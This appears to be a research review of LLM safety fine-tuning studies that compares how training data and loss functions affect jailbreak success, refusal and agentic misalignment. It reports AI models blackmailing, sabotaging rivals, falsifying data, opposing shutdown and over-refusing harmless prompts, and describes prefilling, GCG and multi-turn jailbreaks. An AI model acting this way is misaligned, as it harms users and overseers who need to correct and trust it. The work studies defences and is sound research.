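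Two published samples differ in which reasons the assistant gives and in its attitude to authority, not just in whether it gives reasons. In the sample written without the instruction, the assistant declines to sabotage a rival AI system. It gives an ethical reason, that sabotage would compromise its integrity, but spends most of the response on the rival's poor safety record. In the sample written with the instruction, which comes from a different scenario, the assistant declines to falsify performance data. It lists its obligations, calls the measure used to compare the AI systems inadequate and proposes to object through proper channels. Some of the contrast may come from the scenarios.

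#### A neutral sentence as a control

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the same idea on a trivial behavior, which let them vary the text cheaply. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then counted how often it boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas:

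| Text added to the training responses | Other answers boxed |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same sentence, with the boxed answer left out of the loss | 97.4% |
| A neutral sentence that doesn't mention boxes | 62.5% |

The neutral sentence, a note that the question is one of a larger set, raised the rate by 52 points, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other neutral sentences gave rates from 21.5% upward, so the meaning of the sentence does matter. But if we compared only the first two rows, we would attribute all 84 points to the stated reason, when an irrelevant sentence could produce more than half of that. The matching control for Anthropic's experiment would be safe responses with added text of the same length and tone but no ethical content.

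Part of the effect arises because the model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Once it has written that it boxes its answers, it is more likely to box them, and inserting that sentence at test time also makes boxing more likely. A model that starts by listing its ethical obligations may behave well for the same reason.

De la Fuente and Conmy also trained Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animals and, separately, to value its own continued operation. For each trait, GPT-4.1 wrote one set of responses with an explicit rationale and another with ordinary practical reasons for the same recommendation. The explicit rationale produced a stronger version of both traits. In the self-preservation case, the model's responses opposed shutdown more strongly in scenarios outside its training data. Explicit rationales can therefore help unsafe behavior generalize, as well as safe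 behavior. However, the experiment compares two kinds of reasons rather than reasons with no reasons, because the practical responses also included arguments for keeping the model running.

Reasons may matter less for plain refusals. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the reasoning before each refusal from the training data. For Qwen3-0.6B, the average score on safety tests, where lower is safer, fell slightly from 29.6% to 27.0%, but the effect differed between models. This was the hidden reasoning a model writes before it answers, which Kutasov and colleagues switched off for their datasets. They studied the explanation the user sees.

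### Training on advice instead of test-like scenarios

A model can pass a test because its training data resembled the test. When Kutasov and colleagues enlarged their best set of test-like scenarios to about 85 million tokens, misalignment fell to about 1%. But training on such scenarios did not improve the model's results on a broader automated assessment of its behavior.

They then tried a different kind of data, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more of the network before a person has to approve them. Claude declines to pick a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated outage, and suggests letting the defenses take low-impact, easily reversed measures immediately.

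| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Safe responses to test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the result of a dataset 28 times its size. It also gave the best overall score on the broader assessment, which is stronger evidence of generalization.

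Claude produced the advice data in six steps. It divided its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave) into sections, devised scenarios, drafted prompts, revised them, wrote responses and rewrote them to fit the constitution more closely. Skipping the prompt revision raised misalignment to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, almost as high as without any training.

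This is good evidence that the responses mattered and that the prompts alone did little. The model that wrote the first versions of the responses had already been shown relevant parts of the constitution. That was not enough here, although a similar technique had worked for the test-like scenarios. It is unclear whether the rewrite helped by adding better reasons, changing the recommendations, lengthening the responses or making their tone more thoughtful. A rewrite that changed only the tone would help separate these explanations.

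The advice data was also less independent of the tests than its format suggests, because its prompts targeted the same failure even though they looked different. The researchers started the process by giving Claude a summary of the problem (a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests) and asking for relevant principles from the constitution.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, this is weak evidence of generalization because Anthropic trained both on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. In a later follow-up, Anthropic tested models in other simulated deployments and still found concerning behavior.

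### Training on documents about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. They then ran SFT on ordinary chats. A large set of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail.

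They suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. In support, they found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on new documents could change what the model expects of AIs.

The baseline for the story experiment skipped the document stage, so the models trained on documents also had more training than the baseline. Training a baseline on the same amount of unrelated documents would show how much the extra training contributed. The blackmail rate kept falling as the document collection grew to 350 million tokens, but the smaller collections were not random samples of the larger ones, so their content varied along with their size.

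One comparison came closer to isolating the effect of form. Claude converted each set of documents into chats by writing a user question that each document would answer and lightly rewording the document as the reply. The content stayed nearly the same, but models trained on the documents learned more facts about the constitution and made up fewer false ones than models trained on the chats. The difference was small on open-ended questions about values. The comparison did not measure blackmail.

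### What happened during reinforcement learning

An improvement from SFT could disappear in later training. To check this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

- a baseline trained on generic chat and agent data
- a model trained on the constitution documents and then on the same generic data
- a model trained on the documents and then on high-quality harmlessness data
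- a model trained on the documents and then on answers to questions about its values.

All four versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless behavior. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. Since this stage was the same for all four, the differences at the end came from the earlier data.

Kutasov and colleagues add that the earlier training "interacts positively with RL". This would be an interaction in the sense of the two-by-two table only if reinforcement learning helped some versions more than others. If one version's lead merely persists through reinforcement learning, that is consistent with two separate effects that add up.

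Another experiment changed the prompts used in reinforcement learning. The original prompts consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak, usually with no system prompt. The researchers kept the user's message the same but added descriptions of software tools that the task never required, along with more varied system prompts, some of which described a situation in which helping might be acceptable. Scores on the agentic tests improved somewhat faster when training included the altered prompts. The summary of the work describes the reduction in misalignment as substantial, while the detailed results describe the improvement as small but significant. Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, either could be responsible.

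Kutasov and colleagues also mention using the same sets of prompts in reinforcement learning, "with appropriately aligned rewards", and seeing similar effects, but they give no figures. If this holds generally, the benefit doesn't depend on the SFT loss. The responses could still matter, because the reward has to favor the kind that SFT would have supplied. Anthropic's reward model at the time was poor at this. Selecting the test-like SFT responses by its scores worked even less well than selecting those in which the assistant simply behaved well.

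### Who wrote the responses

The rewritten advice came from Claude itself, and the source of a response can matter apart from the reasons it contains. Wang and colleagues tested this in the DPO experiment described earlier, which varied the source of the pairs. These are their results, averaged over the six models:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | How the pair was labeled | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
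| Preferred by people, from an existing dataset | The model's own | By source | 57% |
| From a larger open model | The model's own | By source | 55% |
| From GPT-4o | The model's own | By source | 54% |
| From any of six small models | From any of the six | By a reward model | 28% |
| Preferred by people, from the same dataset | From the same dataset | By people | 26% |
| From any of 11 models | From any of the 11 | By a reward model | 22% |
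| The model's own | The model's own | By a reward model | 14% |

The test used 100 plain harmful requests from AdvBench, so the ASR measures compliance with direct requests, not resistance to jailbreaks. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. For a single model, a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance, but the self-written pairs did best for all six models.

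The labeling method changed along with the source of the responses. In the three worst versions, the model's own response was always the rejected one, even if it was safer. The models had already had SFT on 50,000 safety examples, so some of their responses were probably refusals, and DPO would have made those refusals less likely. Among the versions labeled by a reward model, using responses from several models instead of one raised the ASR by only 8 to 14 points. Most of the 40-point gap between GPT-4o's responses and self-written ones may therefore come from how the pairs were labeled.

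Two rows of the table use chosen responses from the existing dataset. The ASR was 26% when the rejected responses also came from that dataset, and 57% when they came from the model being trained. Both the chosen and rejected responses in the safer version came from outside the model, so learning from text from other sources can't be the main problem.

Wang and colleagues blame style instead. Across their datasets, the ASR was lowest when a simple classifier could separate the chosen and rejected responses moderately well. They suspect that near-perfect separation reflects a stylistic shortcut, and that poor separation means the pairs contained too little information about safety. They tried to find the shortcut in a dataset with an ASR of 51%. Matching the lengths of the responses changed the ASR to 49%, removing stray formatting raised it to 60%, and matching relevance to the prompt gave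 53%. None of these features explains the failure. The cause could be another feature of style, or pairs that reward the less safe response.

#### When the chosen response is always safer

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* reports that further DPO on four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 chat models lowered their ASR by 10 to 30 points. Mistral 7B and Phi 3 generated the chosen responses, and the model being trained generated the rejected ones. Pairing other models' responses with the model's own worked in this setup, although *More is Less* might suggest that developers should avoid it.

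Here the researchers used only prompts the model had answered unsafely and paired each unsafe answer with a safe one, so DPO never trained the model away from its own refusals. The two studies also differ in their starting models, learning rates and tests, but the contrast supports the view that labeling matters more than source.

The prompts came from Egida, a collection of 2,949 harmful requests, each combined with up to 20 kinds of jailbreak. The researchers varied the number of training pairs, harmful topics and kinds of jailbreak. The number of pairs mattered more than the variety of topics and jailbreaks, and most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except for Qwen 2.5 7B, which kept improving. Even training on a narrow range of examples improved resistance to jailbreaks absent from the training pairs. All four models had previous safety training, so the new pairs may mainly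 have elicited and strengthened refusals they had already learned.

The test's topics and jailbreak templates differed from those in the training data, which makes it harder than most. It was not fully independent, because the test and training requests came from the same public collections and both sets used templates from one family of jailbreaks, ReNeLLM. The starting model also made a large difference. After training on 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

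Some models refused more harmless prompts when trained on more data. Llama 3.1 70B refused over 20% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts after training on nearly 4,000 pairs. With 50,000 pairs, some from other collections, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused up to 35% of such prompts, and 70% of a harder set. Part of a lower ASR at this scale may come from the model refusing more prompts of all kinds.

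Self-written data isn't always better for teaching a behavior. De la Fuente and Conmy had both GPT-4.1 and the model being trained rewrite the same initial responses. SFT on GPT-4.1's versions produced stronger traits, while SFT on the model's own versions preserved more of its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *ThinkSafe* reports a similar trade-off. Training a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on data from Qwen3-1.7B raised its average safety score by 14.3 points, but training on data from another model family consistently weakened reasoning.

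### The format of the requests

A harmful request can ask for a list or a poem without becoming more or less harmful. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to separate 2,134 harmful requests into a format, such as "create a list of", and a topic, such as chemical weapons. Of 36 chat models, 32 had a higher attack success rate on the full requests than on the topics alone.

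This comparison changes more than style, because a bare topic isn't clearly a request. A model may answer it with general information that a judge considers harmless. Xiao and colleagues also found the effect in an experiment with artificial formats. For the OLMo models, the formats of successful requests shared more word pairs with the models' instruction data than the formats of unsuccessful requests did, which suggests that familiar formats make compliance more likely.

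They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions, keeping the tasks the same but rewording the instructions to ask for lists, poems, varied formats or no particular format. Every version raised the attack success rate (ASR), most sharply when the harmful test requests used the same format as the training data. Training on lists caused the largest rise overall and also affected requests in other formats. Mixing in instructions without a format reduced the increase. Whether the format request came at the start or end of the instruction made little difference.

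This experiment isolates style better than most because the harmless tasks stayed the same. But GPT-4o wrote new responses for each format, and a poem about saving money differs from a list of tips in length and content as well as layout. The result is best read as the combined effect of the requested format and everything that changes with it.

#### Matching the format of the safety examples

If training on harmless poems makes a model more willing to write harmful ones, safety examples that ask for poems may prevent it. Xiao and colleagues call this remedy SafeStyle. They mixed 50 safety examples into 10,000 harmless ones and compared examples in varied formats with examples in the same format as the harmless data. For the same Llama model, the ASR on harmful requests in that format changed by the following number of points:

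| Format | No safety examples | Varied formats | Matching format |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

The last two columns show results for the same number of safety examples about the same kinds of harm, so the difference between them is strong evidence that the style of safety data affects how well it works. Matching the style had a large advantage for poems and legal documents but a negligible one for lists.

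The matching examples also had the same format as the test requests, which gave them an advantage. A more realistic test used two ordinary instruction datasets with many formats, and harmful requests in their original wording. Across three models, matching lowered the ASR by only 0.6 to 5.8 points more than varied safety examples did. Xiao and colleagues report that the remedy also worked on formats absent from training.

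Another defense in the comparison changes the loss instead, by limiting how far fine-tuning can alter the first tokens of a response. It kept the Llama model's ASR no more than a point above the original for all six formats. The model's writing improved less than it did without a defense for five of the six formats, but the result shows that a problem caused by the style of the data can be fixed without changing the data.

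### Whether safety data should resemble later training data

SafeStyle adds safety examples during fine-tuning, but a developer who releases a model can't control what data customers fine-tune it on. The model's original safety training therefore has to survive that fine-tuning. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked whether it survives better when the original safety data differs from the fine-tuning data.

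They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on general instructions and on responses to harmful prompts, which the Llama 2 chat model had written. Before that, they compared the internal representations of the safety examples with those of a later fine-tuning dataset, using cosine similarity. They then built safety sets of equal size from the most similar examples, the least similar ones or a random selection, fine-tuned the resulting models on the later data and measured how many harmful requests they answered. With 5,000 safety examples, the results were:

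| Later fine-tuning data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| SAMSum (summaries of chats) | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |

For the two harmless datasets, the least similar safety data did best, but by only 3 to 5 points. The scores are consistent with a test of about 300 prompts. With that many prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, before any variation between training runs. With 100 harmful examples, the least similar data did worst. When the researchers added more safety examples during the later training on Alpaca, the gap grew to 10 points (27.7% versus 17.3%).

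The amount of safety data had a larger effect than its similarity. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model answered 55.3% of harmful requests if it had no earlier safety data and 32.3% if it had the full set of about 7,700 examples.

The 7-billion-parameter models were about equally safe before the later fine-tuning, which makes the comparison fair. The 13-billion-parameter models in a later version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* were not. With 5,000 safety examples, the models trained on the most similar data answered 16.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, compared with 10.3% for those trained on the least similar. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, the rates were 80.3% and 70.0%. Some of that gap existed before fine-tuning, so a difference in durability doesn't explain all of it.

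Choosing examples by similarity also changes their topics and how much they vary. The most similar examples may have been less varied, which could explain a weaker result even if similarity to the later data had no effect of its own. The result doesn't contradict SafeStyle, because the two studies add safety data at different times and measure similarity differently. Adding safety examples that match the format of the fine-tuning data can help during fine-tuning, even if the effect of similar examples from an earlier stage wears off faster.

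The timing of harmless data can matter too. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on Claude-written responses meant to reduce self-interested misbehavior. To limit the loss of other abilities, they also trained it on its own answers to ordinary instructions. Mixing in these answers from the start preserved the safer behavior and most of the model's GPQA accuracy. Adding them only afterward also restored accuracy, but removed some of the safer behavior.

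### An ablation that would separate content from style

The main difficulty in these experiments is that a new response usually differs from the old one in reasons, wording, length and source all at once. Shuffling the reasons among requests would solve part of this problem. For example, one model could write refusals for 1,000 harmful requests, each with a reason that fits the request. A second dataset would attach the same reasons to the wrong requests, so that the reason for refusing to help with fraud follows a request about explosives. Both datasets would have the same wording, source and total number of tokens. If training on the first produces a more robust model, the fit between reason and request must be responsible.

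To measure style as well, a researcher could rewrite each reason in a more thoughtful tone without changing its length or claims, and have people check the result. This gives four datasets:

| | Plain tone | Thoughtful tone |
|---|---|---|
| Reason fits the request | A | B |
| Reason belongs to another request | C | D |

The effects of content and tone can be calculated the same way as those of data and objective in the earlier two-by-two table. If the ASR again has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, five runs per dataset would give each effect a standard error of about 1.3 points. The interaction, which measures whether good reasons help more in a thoughtful tone, would have a standard error of about 2.7 points.

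The same harmless examples should go into all four datasets so that the models don't learn to refuse everything. A fifth dataset, with neutral text in place of the reasons, would show whether extra text helps regardless of its content, as it did for boxed answers. Mismatched reasons could also harm the model's general abilities, so the researcher would need to test them. Repeating the experiment with a second writer would show whether the results depend on the writer.

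The tests should cover topics and jailbreaks absent from the training data, and the researcher should repeat them after fine-tuning the model on harmless data. If C made a model nearly as robust as A, developers would have little reason to believe the model had learned why it should refuse a particular request.

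## Changing the objective while the data stays fixed

The reverse experiment keeps the examples and changes the loss. For the reasons given earlier, researchers have rarely done this cleanly. Most comparisons of objectives also change the data, some slightly and others a great deal.

### Six objectives for harmless fine-tuning

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the most objectives. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on harmless material in four fields. Every run used the same LoRA settings and learning rate and stopped after a fixed number of tokens, between 25,000 and 800,000. Because the model could already refuse, the experiment can't show which objective best teaches refusal.

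Their main claim is that the objectives hardly differ in safety up to 50,000 tokens but diverge sharply from 200,000 onward. In their plots, SFT and DPO lose the most robustness at large budgets and ORPO the least. They also trained four other models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on the mathematics problems. At 25,000 tokens the results clustered by model, but at 400,000 they had begun to cluster by objective. This is plausible, since a short run changes a model little whatever the loss, and the effects of different losses have more time to build up in a long run.

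Their averages over all budgets give much less support to the claim. These are the attack success rates (ASR) for the Llama model, averaged over the jailbreaks:

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
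| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| SFT with a divergence penalty | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend 1.0 to 1.9 points in each direction. For engineering, law and cybersecurity, the six objectives lie within 1.6 points of each other, so these averages don't show a clear difference between them.

The objectives differ clearly only on mathematics, and some of those differences contradict the explanation given by Vennemeyer and colleagues. They credit the divergence penalty with slowing the loss of robustness, but the runs with the penalty have the highest average attack success rate, and plain SFT has the second lowest. If these runs and the plain SFT runs had been equally safe at small budgets and the penalty had helped at large ones, the runs with the penalty would have the lower average.

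One possible reason is that the penalty did very little, since its coefficient was only 0.001. Those runs may have been close to ordinary SFT. In that case the 3-point gap between them mostly reflects variation between training runs, and it is larger than ORPO's 1.7-point lead over SFT. But the penalty may have had some effect, because the penalized model stayed stable on a test of traits such as narcissism while the SFT model drifted.

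The results at the largest budget are also hard to reconcile with the claim. At 800,000 tokens of mathematics, ORPO had an ASR of 8.7% and inoculation prompting 9.3%. If these figures cover the same jailbreaks as the averages, the gap between the two objectives was 0.6 percentage points at the largest budget, compared with 3.3 on average, so their ASRs had converged.

The model also learned less mathematics with ORPO, reaching 60.0% accuracy at 800,000 tokens, compared with 73.5% with inoculation prompting. A model that has learned less from the new data may have changed less overall, and this alone could preserve its refusals. Comparing the objectives at equal accuracy would test this explanation.

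DPO and ORPO are the best-matched pair in the study because both used the unsafe rejected responses that the other objectives lacked, and ORPO mainly adds an SFT term. ORPO's ASR was 2.3 points lower than DPO's in mathematics, 0.6 points higher in engineering and nearly the same in the other two fields. The unsafe responses therefore can't fully explain ORPO's result in mathematics, but its loss had no similar advantage in the other fields.

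### Whether DPO is badly suited to teaching refusal

Zhao and colleagues make a theoretical case that the DPO loss is a poor way to teach refusal, whatever the data. To follow it, treat each response as a single token. The network gives every possible response $y$ a score $s_y$, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The gradient of a log-probability is then

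$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla s_y - \sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y')\, \nabla s_{y'}$$

The sum is the same for every response, so it cancels in the DPO gradient given earlier, which becomes

$$-\frac{1}{\beta} \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = w \left( \nabla s_{y_w} - \nabla s_{y_l} \right), \qquad w = \sigma\big( -\beta\, ( m(y_w) - m(y_l) ) \big)$$

As before, $m(y)$ is how far training has moved the log-probability of a response. Zhao and colleagues draw two conclusions from this formula.

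The first concerns the weight $w$, which fell from 0.5 to 0.12 in the earlier example with the break-in instructions. The probability of the refusal in that example could have risen from just 0.1% to 0.7%, so the model might still almost never give it. Once the gap $m(y_w) - m(y_l)$ reaches 10, the weight is below 0.01 and training on the pair has practically stopped.

The second concerns all the other responses, which the formula leaves out. This omission wouldn't matter much if the network could adjust each logit separately. Raising $s_{y_w}$ and lowering $s_{y_l}$ by the same small amount changes $\log \pi_\theta(y_w)$ in proportion to $1 - \pi_\theta(y_w) + \pi_\theta(y_l)$, which is never negative, so the refusal could not become less likely. But the logits share parameters, so an update that raises the refusal's logit may raise the logits of unrelated responses even more, making the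 refusal less likely.

#### When DPO removes refusals

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) documents an extreme case of this. It used DPO to train two chat models solely to refuse harmful prompts. The models were already fairly safe, so both responses in a preference pair were often refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

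When two responses are very similar, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other, and different responses become more likely. In a simpler experiment in the same work, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" much more likely.

Both the loss and the preference pairs contributed to this failure. The loss mattered because SFT on the preferred refusals would have raised their probability, and the pairs mattered because the effect depends on how similar the two responses are. This is an interaction in the sense of the two-by-two table, since a set of refusals that would be harmless under SFT can be damaging under DPO.

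#### A loss with two separate parts

To fix both problems, Zhao and colleagues replace the comparison with two separate terms, in a method they call DOOR (dual-objective optimization for refusal):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, y_{l,<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\big( -\beta\, m(y_l) \big)$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on the refusal, with one change to the data. The model first sees the opening tokens of the harmful response, $y_{l,<k}$, and learns to break off and refuse. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful response relative to the reference model. Without the harmful opening, the gradient is

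$$-\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \nabla s_{y_w} - c\, \nabla s_{y_l} - (1 - c) \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla s_y, \qquad c = 2\,\sigma\big( \beta\, m(y_l) \big)$$

(The published version of $c$ lacks the factor of 2, which doesn't affect the argument.) The refusal's logit now has a constant weight of 1, however wide the gap becomes. As the harmful response becomes less likely, $c$ falls from 1 toward 0, and the last term lowers the logits of all responses more strongly, including those that aren't in the data.

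Plain SFT also has both properties, because its gradient is $\nabla s_{y_w} - \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \nabla s_y$. If the argument is correct, SFT should also teach refusal better than DPO.

#### Results

Zhao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. All the training methods in the table used harmful openings. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. GCG and AutoDAN search automatically for text that makes the model comply, and the multi-turn attack works toward the harmful request over several messages. The figures are for Llama, and the first four columns show ASR:

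| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| SFT | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| Weighted DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

SFT clearly beats DPO only on prefilling. On the other attacks the two are nearly tied. For Gemma, DPO did better on the multi-turn attack (44.6% against 50.5% for SFT), but roughly 100 dialogues are too few to establish a difference of that size. So the gradient argument predicts the result only for the attack that most resembles the harmful openings in the training data.

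More direct evidence also supports the proposed mechanism. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the tokens of a safe response a lower probability than the untrained model did.

DPO and DOOR both learned from the same refusals and harmful responses, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss than comparing DPO with SFT. DOOR had a lower ASR than DPO on all four attacks for Llama and on three of four for Gemma. However, every run mixed the safety loss with an SFT loss on harmless examples, in fixed proportions of 20% and 80%. Because the safety losses have different scales, the same proportions can give safety more influence in one run than in another. Tuning the mix separately for each loss would make the comparison fairer.

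The weighted version of DOOR gives more weight to tokens that mark a shift toward refusal, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing a safety-trained model, such as one trained with DPO, with the reference model. It had the lowest attack success rate for Llama, but refused more often on XSTest than plain DOOR.

The same experiments show that the data also matters. Removing the harmful openings from the DPO training data made the model much more vulnerable to prefilling, especially with longer openings.

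DPO doesn't always increase over-refusal. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, first trained a model with SFT on the smaller of its two datasets, and the model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO lowered this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. The researchers say that DPO widens the gap between a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer, but that doesn't by itself explain why the model refused fewer harmless prompts. The DPO stage also added rejected responses and more training, so the result doesn't show that the change in loss alone caused the improvement.

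### What different objectives change inside the model

Two objectives may produce similar scores in different ways, so some researchers have compared the models' internal workings. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning* (2024) used synthetic tasks to compare SFT, DPO and unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain responses, and found that they had much in common. All three made small changes to the weights of the MLP layers, which process each token separately. These changes moved unsafe inputs toward the weights' null space, the set of inputs that a layer maps to zero. Safe and unsafe inputs then formed separate clusters, and jailbreaks succeeded because their activations lay closer to those of safe inputs.

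Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, conclude instead that the training method reshapes how a model computes refusals. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: SFT, SFT on responses that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO.

They calculated each model's refusal direction and also used activation patching to find which parts of the network refusal depends on. Activation patching copies some of the activations from a harmless prompt into the model's run on a harmful one and measures how far the model moves from refusing to complying.

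In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. Patching results were less consistent across models. In Llama, the most important component after SFT was an attention head (a part that moves information between tokens) that worked against refusal, with an effect of −0.33 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. After SFT with reasoning, it was an MLP layer that supported refusal, with an effect of 0.90. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP layers. In Qwen, MLP layers mattered most under all three methods.

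SFT and SFT with reasoning use the same loss and differ only in the text of the responses, so the internal difference between them, the largest and most consistent in the study, comes from the data. Switching from SFT to ORPO changed the refusal direction less, even though it changed both the loss and the data. These results fit an emphasis on the data at least as well as they fit Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that the method matters and "not just data".

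The internal differences in the reasoning models don't seem to arise merely because the models are about to write out their reasoning. Gemma and Qwen wrote out their reasoning before every answer, but Llama often refused plainly harmful requests without any visible reasoning, and its refusal direction showed the same contrast.

#### Attack success rates

Each cell below gives the results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen in that order, as percentages. The first two columns show ASR on jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and on a mix of direct requests and jailbreaks from StrongREJECT:

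| Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 / 59.1 / 51.2 | 65.5 / 72.1 / 33.3 | 6.0 / 0.4 / 17.2 |
| SFT | 47.8 / 44.2 / 35.3 | 34.3 / 31.0 / 7.4 | 59.6 / 36.0 / 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3 / 38.6 / 36.6 | 6.7 / 7.9 / 4.3 | 42.8 / 0.8 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8 / 3.4 / 18.8 | 1.2 / 0.0 / 3.8 | 34.4 / 31.6 / 32.0 |

Adding reasoning to the SFT data achieved most of ORPO's improvement on StrongREJECT but helped little on WildJailbreak, where ORPO cut the attack success rate by about half or more in every model.

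The data changed along with the loss, so this result can't be credited to the ORPO loss alone. The SFT runs used 16,000 harmless instructions and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, so its run used 11,179 prompts, apparently all from BeaverTails. Training almost entirely on safety examples could itself make a model resist more attacks. It might also make the model refuse more harmless questions, but the ORPO models refused fewer than the SFT models did, which is evidence for the loss. A fair test would be to run SFT on ORPO's chosen responses.

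ORPO may also have made the models less capable overall. The Llama model answered 28.5% of 200 multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly after ORPO, compared with 35.5% after SFT. Guessing would score about 25%, so the ORPO model may have given some harmless answers to jailbreaks because it was unable to give harmful ones.

#### A study that ranks ORPO last

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, found the opposite order. They started from a single SFT checkpoint of the original LLaMA-7B and trained it further with PPO, DPO, ORPO or KTO (which trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable). All four methods used the same mix of general and safety preference data. PPO and DPO gave the best safety scores. ORPO gave the worst, and its scores dropped sharply on prompts from unfamiliar datasets.

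Janiak and colleagues' comparison of DPO and ORPO is better controlled than Nguyen and colleagues', since both methods started from the same model and used the same preference data. But the two studies measure different things. Janiak and colleagues combined three measures into one score: harmful requests answered, harmless requests refused, and a judge's rating of harmlessness. They tested harmful questions without jailbreaks, and they applied ORPO to a model that had already had SFT, whereas Nguyen and colleagues applied it to base models. Any of these differences could have reversed the ranking, so greater robustness is not a general property of the ORPO loss.

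### Reinforcement learning and self-written responses

A comparison with reinforcement learning can't keep the responses the same, but it can match the prompts, the starting model and the amount of computation. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) matches all three in developing a method called TARS.

The researchers briefly trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct with SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, then trained copies of the result on 2,000 prompts in four ways. In TARS, the model reasons before answering and learns through GRPO from eight of its own responses per prompt. The SFT version learned to imitate eight responses per prompt from DeepSeek-R1. For the DPO version, the researchers ranked eight responses by the same reward, formed four pairs, and added an SFT term to the loss. The fourth version used reinforcement learning without reasoning.

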